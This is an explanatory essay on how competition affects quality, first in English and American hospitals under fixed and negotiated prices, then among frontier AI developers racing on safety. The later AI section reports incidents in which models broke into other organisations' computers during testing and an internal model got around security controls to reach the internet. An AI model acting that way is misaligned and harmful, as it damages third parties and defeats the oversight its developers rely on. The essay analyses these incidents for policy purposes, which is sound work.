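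Some of these ideas are already being tried. The FDA is developing ratings of how well factories manage quality, and two other organisations are developing measures of reliability for large buyers, but in March 2026 all three programmes were still at an early or pilot stage. The Department of Defense has hired an independent laboratory, Valisure, to test drugs. In June 2026 a witness argued before the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) that independent chemical tests can produce in weeks a conclusion that would otherwise take years. Such tests would make the FDA less dependent on manufacturers' own data, but the agency would still need another supplier before it could close a factory whose drugs failed.

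## Hospitals competing under fixed prices and under free prices

Makers of generic drugs compete mainly on price, and buyers rarely reward the better factories. Hospitals compete on price in some systems, but in others a government or public insurer sets what they receive for each treatment. England has tried both arrangements within 20 years, so researchers could compare how competition affected patients under each. They mostly judged hospitals by how many patients died.

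### Why the pricing rule should matter

Patients with insurance or free care have little reason to look for a cheap hospital. If the government also fixes the price, hospitals can compete only on quality. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) explains that if the fixed price exceeds the cost of treating one more patient, hospitals should improve quality to win patients from each other until they have spent the profit. US airlines competed on service for the same reason before 1978. If the fixed price is below that cost, a hospital loses money on every extra patient and has a reason to let quality slip so that patients go elsewhere.

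When hospitals set their own prices, the result depends on how buyers react to price and to quality. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage of its patients that a hospital loses if it raises its price by 1 per cent. The quality elasticity is the percentage it gains if it spends 1 per cent more on quality. The economists Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner showed in 1954 that a firm earns the most profit when

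spending on quality / revenue = quality elasticity / price elasticity

Suppose a hospital's quality elasticity is 0.2 and its price elasticity is 2. At that price elasticity, the most profitable price leaves the hospital half of what each patient pays after the cost of treatment. If it spends 1 per cent more on quality, it gains 0.2 per cent more patients, and its half of their payments equals 0.1 per cent of its revenue. The extra spending is worthwhile as long as it costs less than that, so the hospital raises its quality budget until it reaches 10 per cent of revenue.

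Suppose that new rivals raise the two elasticities to 0.3 and 4. Better quality attracts more patients than before, but the hospital keeps only a quarter of what they pay, so the share it spends on quality falls to 7.5 per cent. If the government had fixed the price so that the hospital still kept half, the share would have risen to 15 per cent.

Free prices do not always have this effect. If competition had raised the quality elasticity to 0.5 instead of 0.3, the share would have risen to 12.5 per cent even with a price elasticity of 4. But buyers can usually compare prices more easily than treatment, so they may well react more strongly to price.

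Competition may increase spending on quality without helping patients. *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1999) describes the theory of a "medical arms race", in which hospitals compete by offering equipment and treatment that patients do not need. Death rates are therefore a better measure than spending of whether competition helps patients.

### England before and after 2006

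Taxes pay for the National Health Service (NHS), which is free to patients. In 1991 the government separated the hospitals from the local bodies that bought care for patients. Hospitals then competed for contracts on price and quality, although buyers had very little information about quality.

Studies of this market by Propper and her colleagues in 2004 and 2008 found that more heart attack patients died where hospitals had more rivals within 30 minutes' travel. Hospitals may have moved money away from care that buyers could not see and used it to shorten waiting times, which buyers could see. However, most researchers think the 1990s market gave hospitals only weak financial incentives, which makes it harder to be sure that competition caused the extra deaths.

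A new government discouraged competition after 1997, then brought it back in a different form. From January 2006, general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who refer patients to hospital, had to offer patients a choice of hospitals for planned treatment. The government phased in a fixed price for each type of treatment, so a hospital that attracted more patients received more money. Patients and GPs could look up waiting times, and from 2007 a public website listed infection and death rates.

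Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, used the records of 433,325 people who had heart attacks between 2002 and 2008. Because the reform covered all of England at once, they used a form of difference-in-differences to compare areas where patients had several hospitals within reach with areas where patients had few. They measured competition around each GP's practice using five common planned treatments, including hip replacements and cataract operations.

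Before the reform, the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack was falling at about the same pace in areas with more hospital competition and areas with less. Afterwards it fell faster in the more competitive areas. An increase of one standard deviation in competition went with an extra fall of 0.31 percentage points a year, when the average death rate was 13.8 per cent. An area with four equally large hospitals had an extra fall of 0.39 points a year compared with an area with two. Cooper and his co-authors estimate that the reform prevented about 300 deaths a year.

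That estimate assumes that areas with little competition show what would have happened everywhere without the reform. The national death rate fell by about 0.56 points a year from 2002 to 2005 and by about the same amount from 2006 to 2008. The evidence is therefore only that death rates fell faster in competitive areas than in others.

Gaynor and his co-authors compared hospitals in 2003 and 2007. They measured concentration by summing the squares of each hospital's share of local patients, so an area with two equal hospitals scores 0.5 and one with four scores 0.25. Because a good hospital may draw patients from all around and so appear to have little competition, they calculated the shares from where patients were likely to go, given their distance from each hospital and a few other characteristics, rather than where they went. They took this method from Kessler and McClellan.

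After the reform, the in-hospital death rate for heart attack patients was 2.46 per cent lower when concentration was 10 per cent lower, a difference of about a third of a percentage point on an average of 13.2 per cent. Patients also left hospital sooner, and hospitals did not spend more. Gaynor and his co-authors valued the lives saved by the small fall in concentration between 2003 and 2007 at about £227 million, or 0.2 per cent of the NHS budget.

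In 2003, when hospitals still negotiated most of their prices, heart attack patients were more likely to die in hospitals that faced more competition. By 2007, when prices were fixed, they were less likely to die in those hospitals. Together with Propper's studies of the 1990s, these results link competition in the same industry to worse care under negotiated prices and better care under fixed prices.

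The pricing rule probably contributed to the reversal, but patients had also gained a choice of hospital, and they and their GPs could see more about each hospital's quality. In terms of the Dorfman–Steiner condition, fixed prices protected the hospital's margin, while better information could have raised the quality elasticity. The English studies cannot separate these two effects.

### Are heart attacks a fair test?

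Ambulances usually take people with heart attacks to the nearest suitable hospital, and the choice of hospital that the government introduced in 2006 did not apply to them. Allyson Pollock and other public health researchers argued in *The Lancet* in 2011 that no evidence showed that patient choice had saved lives. In a government survey published in 2009, only 45 per cent of patients who were supposed to have a choice recalled being offered one.

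Cooper and colleagues chose heart attacks partly because patients have little choice of hospital. A hospital competing for hip replacements might make its results look better by accepting healthier patients, but it cannot easily do this with emergencies. Cooper and colleagues argue that competition for planned treatment makes managers improve the whole hospital, including its emergency care. A separate study of English hospitals supports part of this argument. Hospitals facing more competition had better management, and a one-standard-deviation improvement in management was associated with a heart attack death rate 0.66 percentage points lower.

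Another objection is that competitive areas are mostly towns and cities, which may have improved for other reasons. In an earlier version of their paper, Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2010) suggested that competition might have led hospitals to give clot-dissolving drugs sooner or to adopt angioplasty, a procedure that opens blocked arteries. If city hospitals would have made these changes sooner anyway, the estimated effect of competition would include gains that competition didn't cause.

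The published paper tests for this in several ways. Living in a city had no significant effect of its own, although the estimate was about half as large as the one for competition. Competition between local secondary schools, which also tends to be greater in towns, had almost no effect on heart attack deaths. Gaynor and colleagues repeated their own analysis for 2001 to 2003, before the reform, and found no effect. These tests make a general urban trend less likely, but they do not rule out a new treatment that reached competitive areas first at about the time of the reform.

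Gaynor and his co-authors also answer the complaint about ambulances better. They found that deaths from all causes fell more where there was more competition, by about 0.7 per cent for a 10 per cent difference in concentration, and that leaving out heart attacks hardly changed the result. Hospitals with low death rates in 2003 also gained more patients by 2007 than hospitals with high ones, so some patients or their GPs were apparently responding to quality, whether or not they had looked up the figures.

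It is still unclear how well heart attack deaths represent the rest of a hospital's work. In England, the correlation between hospitals' heart attack death rates and their overall death rates was 0.33, so heart attack death rates account for only about a ninth of the variation in overall death rates. *Hospital Competition, Quality, and Expenditures in the U.S. Medicare Population* (Colla, Bynum and colleagues, 2016) found almost no correlation between heart attack deaths and complications after hip or knee replacements.

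Colla and her co-authors also studied hip and knee replacements, where competition should have the most effect. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed price for each type of case, these operations are profitable, and patients have weeks to choose a hospital. Yet in data from 1,376 hospitals in 2010 and 2011, competition had almost no relation to complications, which affected 9 to 10 per cent of patients.

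Even their heart attack results were mixed. In a simple comparison, an increase of two standard deviations in competition was associated with a death rate 0.67 percentage points lower, against an average of 14.8 per cent. The link disappeared when they predicted competition from travel times to account for good hospitals attracting more patients. But hospitals facing more competition more often ensured that patients took recommended heart drugs after going home.

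The theory predicts the largest effect where Colla and her co-authors found the least, which is a serious problem for it. Their result is weaker evidence against the English studies, because those followed the same areas or hospitals through a reform, while the American study compared different hospitals over a single period. Medicare is also only one of many insurers in the United States, so a hospital there may have less reason to respond to Medicare's prices. Patients could see only part of a hospital's quality, since Medicare patients could then find published death rates for heart attacks but not complication rates for joint replacements.

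Studies of other illnesses also disagree. *Hospital Competition, Managed Care, and Mortality After Hospitalization for Medical Conditions* found lower death rates in more competitive parts of California for three to five of six conditions, depending on how it measured competition. In China, *Heterogeneous effects of hospital competition on inpatient quality* found that competition was associated with more deaths from pneumonia and chronic lung disease. The paper attributes this partly to the sickest patients preferring large hospitals, which tend to be in cities with many other hospitals. If so, competition did not cause all of the extra deaths.

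### When the fixed price is too low

Kessler and McClellan studied older Medicare patients outside rural areas who had heart attacks between 1985 and 1994. In the 1980s, it was unclear whether competition did more good than harm. In the 1990s, competition reduced both costs and deaths. According to Gaynor and his co-authors, the one-year death rate was 3.37 percentage points lower for patients in the least concentrated quarter of markets than for those in the most concentrated quarter.

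Medicare paid fixed prices in both decades, so the pricing rule alone cannot explain why the effect changed. Kessler and McClellan attribute part of the change to the growth of health maintenance organisations (HMOs). These private insurers negotiate prices with hospitals and usually send their members only to hospitals they contract with.

Gowrisankaran and Town (2002), in *Competition, Payers, and Hospital Quality*, tried to separate the effects of Medicare and HMOs. They assumed that a hospital treats all its patients about equally well, whoever pays, so its overall quality depends on which patients it wants to attract. They studied deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia at Los Angeles County hospitals between 1989 and 1993. They calculated an index of market power for each hospital and type of insurer, which rises when more of the insurer's patients live nearby or fewer rivals compete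 for them. The table gives the change in deaths associated with a 10 per cent rise in the index.

| Patients the hospital competes for | Heart attack deaths | Pneumonia deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare (fixed price) | 3.5% fewer | 3.4% fewer |
| HMO (negotiated price) | 3.4% more | 1.0% more (not significant) |

More competition for Medicare patients was therefore associated with more deaths, while more competition for HMO patients was associated with fewer. For heart attacks, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

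This is the reverse of what happened in England. Gowrisankaran and Town suggest that Medicare paid too little, so hospitals had no reason to compete for its patients. They did not measure the hospitals' margins directly, but Cooper and colleagues cite a study by Shen that found cuts in Medicare payments led to more deaths, particularly in competitive markets, as the theory predicts.

The HMO result shows that price competition need not harm quality if the buyer can judge it. An HMO buys care for thousands of people and can drop a poor hospital from its network more easily than an individual patient or a badly informed public buyer can avoid one. Other research on negotiated prices is inconclusive. *Competition and quality indicators in the health care sector*, a Dutch study, cites a review of that research that found effects on quality ranging from negative to positive.

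There are two reasons to be cautious about the Los Angeles figures. First, Gowrisankaran and Town's index combines the number of patients with the number of rivals, so hospitals with many Medicare patients nearby may have had fewer deaths because they had more practice. Second, the indices for different insurers moved closely together, and on average a hospital's indices for the other insurers explained 90 per cent of the variation in any one of them. With only about a hundred hospitals, the effects of such similar measures are difficult to separate, and opposite effects can appear by chance. However, a later conference paper, *Competition and Quality Choice in Hospital Markets*, also found that competition for Medicare patients and for privately insured ones generally had opposite effects on patients' health, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

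Patients with advanced dementia provide another test of how hospitals treat patients from whom they gain little. These patients often stay for a long time and need a lot of nursing, so the fixed payment may not cover their cost. Colla and colleagues studied how often hospitals gave them feeding tubes near the end of life, which geriatricians consider poor care because the tubes cause complications and discomfort.

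On average, 6.2 per cent of the patients had a feeding tube. A two-standard-deviation increase in competition raised this share by 1.4 percentage points, although the estimate was smaller and less certain when the researchers used travel times to predict competition. They suggest that hospitals with more rivals have more opportunity to discourage unprofitable patients. Nobody has shown that managers intended this, and many of these patients arrive by ambulance from nursing homes without choosing the hospital. But the result is consistent with the theory that fixed prices protect patients only when the price covers the cost of their treatment.

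### What happens after mergers

When neighbouring hospitals merge, patients have fewer independent hospitals to choose from. If competition improves care, these mergers should make care worse, unless the larger hospital improves care by treating more patients or coordinating their treatment.

Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper studied English mergers between 1997 and 2006, when hospitals still negotiated most of their prices. They found little evidence that patients benefited, and waiting times rose. In 2020 Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues compared 246 American hospitals that changed owners with hospitals that did not. Patients reported slightly worse experiences after the change, but death and readmission rates did not change measurably. Many of these deals join hospitals in different towns, so they provide weaker evidence about local competition than mergers between neighbouring hospitals would.

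Colla and her co-authors suggest that higher prices for private insurers, rather than the effect on quality, could be American regulators' most important reason to oppose a hospital merger. Medicare's prices stay the same after a merger, but a hospital with fewer rivals can charge private insurers more.

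## Frontier AI developers on the same six questions

Competition between English hospitals was associated with worse care under one set of rules and better care under another. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, thinks competition between AI companies could also either worsen or improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He also says that Anthropic tries to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Anthropic's main American rivals are OpenAI (the maker of GPT), Google, Meta and xAI.

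### What customers and recruits can see

Customers can quickly tell whether a model writes good code, but not whether it will break into another company's computers while trying to finish a task. Askell and colleagues compare this with aviation software, which passengers can't evaluate either.

Developers may not know the answer themselves, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. In several of the earlier cases, someone inside the firm knew about the hidden problem. Takata, for example, knew it had falsified its test results. An AI developer can report its results honestly and still be wrong, and if it is overconfident, it will unintentionally spend too little on safety.

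Amodei's case for a race to the top depends less on customers than on recruits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, quotes him as saying that when people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The commentary replies that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters.

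Skilled researchers are scarce, so they could plausibly influence a developer more than any single customer does. But they can reward only the practices they have heard of, much as crash ratings at first led carmakers to improve only the side of the car that testers hit. The evidence also comes from Amodei himself, describing a strategy he chose.

### Who gets hurt and who pays

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The victims of such break-ins, like those of truck crashes, need not be customers of the firm that harms them. Askell and colleagues add that some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are hard to blame on any one company.

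Courts could make developers pay for the damage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, worked out how much a monopolist should pay. A firm that paid for all the harm but kept only part of the benefit would be too cautious. Its incentives match society's when

harm the firm does not pay for / harm it pays for = customers' gain / firm's profit

If customers gain $4 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a fifth of the harm, or $200 billion for a disaster that cost $1 trillion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Even a developer that rich could not pay its share of a very large disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the most harmful disasters.

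### Speed, prices and money

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. A six-week delay would use up half of a developer's three-month lead, and Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

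Developers also compete on price. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports a common industry view that users switch between models according to cost and convenience. Arbel and Tokson argue that being first is worth less than people assume, because rivals copy new ideas quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson write mainly about competition between the United States and China, but their argument also applies to companies.

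Choi and colleagues give reasons an early lead might last. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, and an assistant that has learned someone's habits is inconvenient to replace. A developer with a better model can also use it to build the next one. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, models design better successors without human guidance. Askell and colleagues warn that if progress came that suddenly, lawsuits and customers' reactions would be too slow to restrain the leader. But Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to let rivals catch up.

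Companies may rush to gain a small lead even if it is worth little in the long run. Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed when the second company is far behind. If customers switch easily and the leading companies are a few months apart, each has a strong reason to hurry.

Time and chips are scarcer than money at Anthropic, so lack of money does not explain the pressure there. The company had reported two profitable quarters in a row by September, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Its financial position is closer to Boeing's in 2011 than to a small airline's after a bad year. It could afford to move dozens of engineers from improving its models to work such as safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Safety work also competes for chips, since a chip that runs safety experiments cannot train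 the next model at the same time.

Anthropic now also has to answer to public shareholders. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that the company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's price for a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not see the six-week delay as a disaster.

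### The legal minimum and the auditor

American states have led in regulating AI so far, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order requiring developers to report on safety. The nearest thing to a national standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed in September 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. The accord is also harder to check than the car makers' promise on emergency braking, because there is no good way to measure whether a company has controlled the risks of its AI.

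The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, much as port inspection covers foreign ships. This partly addresses a concern Askell and colleagues raised in 2019, that AI companies could avoid a national law by moving elsewhere.

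Illinois now has an audit law, and California has a register of auditors. How much audits achieve will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. A register can keep out unqualified firms, but if a developer may pick any firm on the list and pays its fee, auditors still have a reason to be lenient, as issuer-paid rating agencies did. Because there are few developers, an auditor that loses one client loses a large part of its market, which strengthens the incentive to be lenient.

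Amodei wants federal law to require testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. An auditor that approved a dangerous model could then lose its licence, though the developer might still choose which licensed firm to hire. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees. They would see far more than an auditor who only reads documents, but the company can end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

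Amodei says federal law should set minimum requirements and states should mostly be free to go further. Some politicians think his proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### How failures came to light

The table lists the incidents that KTVU describes.

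| Developer | What its models did | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, an AI company | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI took responsibility about a week later |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced what it had found |
| Meta | Broke into another company | Meta said that a test run by an outside security firm had wrongly given the model internet access |
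| Google | Broke into three companies | Google disclosed the attacks four months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them |
| Possibly OpenAI | Tried to hack a Canadian government website | Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, published its findings |

KTVU mentions no incident that a regulator's inspection uncovered. Victims, journalists and outside researchers found some of the incidents, and the developers disclosed others themselves. Anthropic deserves some credit for searching its own records, and ranking developers by the number of incidents they admit would penalise it for that.

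Some problems lasted for months before anyone noticed. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI discovered only after the attack on Hugging Face that models it was training had access to what was in effect a shared message board. This delay is shorter than the years Takata's propellant took to decay, but a developer may have released another model by then.

### What developers did under pressure

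Anthropic made the clearest retreat in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Competition explains this change well, since the new condition depends on what rivals can do.

OpenAI had already adopted a similar principle. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. This is arguably reasonable, because one company's safeguards prevent less harm once a rival sells the same dangerous capability without them. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could give all the others a reason to do less. The clause's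 existence does not show that OpenAI has ever used it.

Developers have also accepted delays. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. It then halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities in August after discovering its three break-ins.

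Competition on speed cannot explain these decisions, because each slowed the company down. The pauses mostly followed known failures, which are risky to ignore. If OpenAI had released a model that acted beyond its instructions, it could have lost customers or faced lawsuits and new laws. The pauses fit the view that outsiders punish unsafe firms, but we can infer little from them about how much care developers take when nothing has gone wrong.

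Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test of that, because Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted it. He says the company wanted time to improve its models' alignment (how well they follow human intentions and values) and to protect the trained models from theft. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will recover some of the lost time. It also kept competing for customers while it delayed the next generation, because it had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month.

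Karpf doubts that a company leading in AI should decide how fast the whole industry moves. His objection applies better to an industry-wide slowdown, which could help the leader keep its lead, than to Anthropic's own delay, which would shrink its lead if rivals did not also slow down. Anthropic may have had other motives too, since Democrats were about to take control of Congress and calls for stricter laws were growing.

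Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of how much competition limits what a company will do alone. He suggests that the law might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long. He calls this a small first step, so the company may extend it. But we would expect this difference from a firm that wants a stricter rule for everyone than it can follow alone without falling behind its competitors.

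OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a similar difficulty. The company says its September pause hurt it competitively, and that it makes safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply. A developer that cannot see whether others are being careful may assume they are not. Both companies benefit from saying that restraint hurt them, so we should not take their word for how much it did.

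Employees have also pressed for restraint, publishing a letter in July 2026 that urged the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown. They can see more of the quality that a developer's customers find hard to judge, but they may lose their jobs or the value of their shares if they complain.

### Comparisons with aviation and medicine

Will Hunt's 2020 study, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, is the best-known argument from another industry against a race to the bottom. Hunt interviewed people in aviation and examined how the industry was adopting automation. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety. Although thin profit margins gave airlines strong reasons to save money, firms first used AI for tasks such as planning routes and predicting maintenance, where mistakes were less dangerous.

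Hunt's explanation combines strict regulation, slow certification and the serious damage a crash does to a firm's reputation. Aviation companies also share information about their mistakes and avoid claiming to be safer than their rivals, because any crash frightens passengers away from the whole industry. Gupta describes an Airbus advertisement that hinted its aircraft were safer than Boeing's. Airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

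Boeing's MCAS software complicates this account because Boeing rushed the development of this automation. Gupta treats the 737 MAX crashes as proof of how severe the penalties can be, but the prospect of those penalties did not prevent the crashes. Hunt may still be right that aviation is usually cautious. He gives FAA approval as one of the main reasons, but AI developers do not need a similar agency's approval before they sell each new model in the United States.

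The same difference weakens the comparison with drug makers. Askell and colleagues think these firms rarely race to the bottom because regulation, liability, industry standards and customers together make an unsafe drug costly for its maker. A company must complete clinical trials before it can sell a new drug, so skipping them would not get the drug to market sooner.

In generic drugs, the evidence of cost-cutting is strongest in the factories, after the FDA has approved the drug. A frontier developer similarly makes many of its safety decisions outside any approval process, including how it trains a model and how it uses the model internally before release. A check just before release would be too late for some risks, such as the 2026 break-ins, which happened during testing.

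### Models of an AI race

Economists have begun to model AI races mathematically. Their models can show what follows from certain assumptions, but don't record how developers behaved.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three developers that divide their computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. Each gains by finishing first and considers only its own losses if a catastrophe destroys all three. The table gives the main results for the period in which AI goes from automating software research to surpassing human scientists in every field.

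| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No common rule | 75% |
| Every developer spends 25% of its computing power on safety, with no speed limit | 53.6% |
| Common speed limit that is best for the developers together | 4.1% |

The race takes 18 months without a common rule and 69 months with the speed limit. If one developer slows down alone, the others slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less. The model supports Amodei's view that voluntary action is insufficient and suggests that the White House accord would not slow the race.

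These numbers are illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from another group's scenario, and the author chose the strength of competition so that the developers would race at an assumed speed. The model therefore cannot test whether competition makes real companies race. In the model, developers would also slow to the common pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. If Arbel and Tokson are right that knowledge leaks quickly, the real incentive to race may be weaker than in the model.

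*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Each would prefer that nobody reach AGI, but none gains enough by stopping alone.

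Choi and colleagues found that competition can also have the opposite effect. In their model, two firms decide whether to release a new technology now or test it first. An advantage to releasing first can make both release too early, especially if their systems are so similar that probably either both are safe or both are unsafe. But a firm may wait and learn from what happens when its rival takes the risk. If the danger is great enough, neither releases early. The model assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product, which may not be true of an AI system that someone has copied or that has escaped its developer's control.

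The laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. It analysed 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round they chose a safe option, which moved them forward one step, or an unsafe one, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent instead of 60 per cent, but the higher maximum made no significant difference.

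The result about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. It was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of that analysis. The opponent's last move predicted unsafe choices much more reliably. After an opponent chose the unsafe option, a player's odds of choosing it rose by more than 80 per cent. People seem to copy a rival's recklessness even when they endanger themselves by doing so. The game had no third parties to hurt, so it cannot show whether players would have been more careful with other people's safety.
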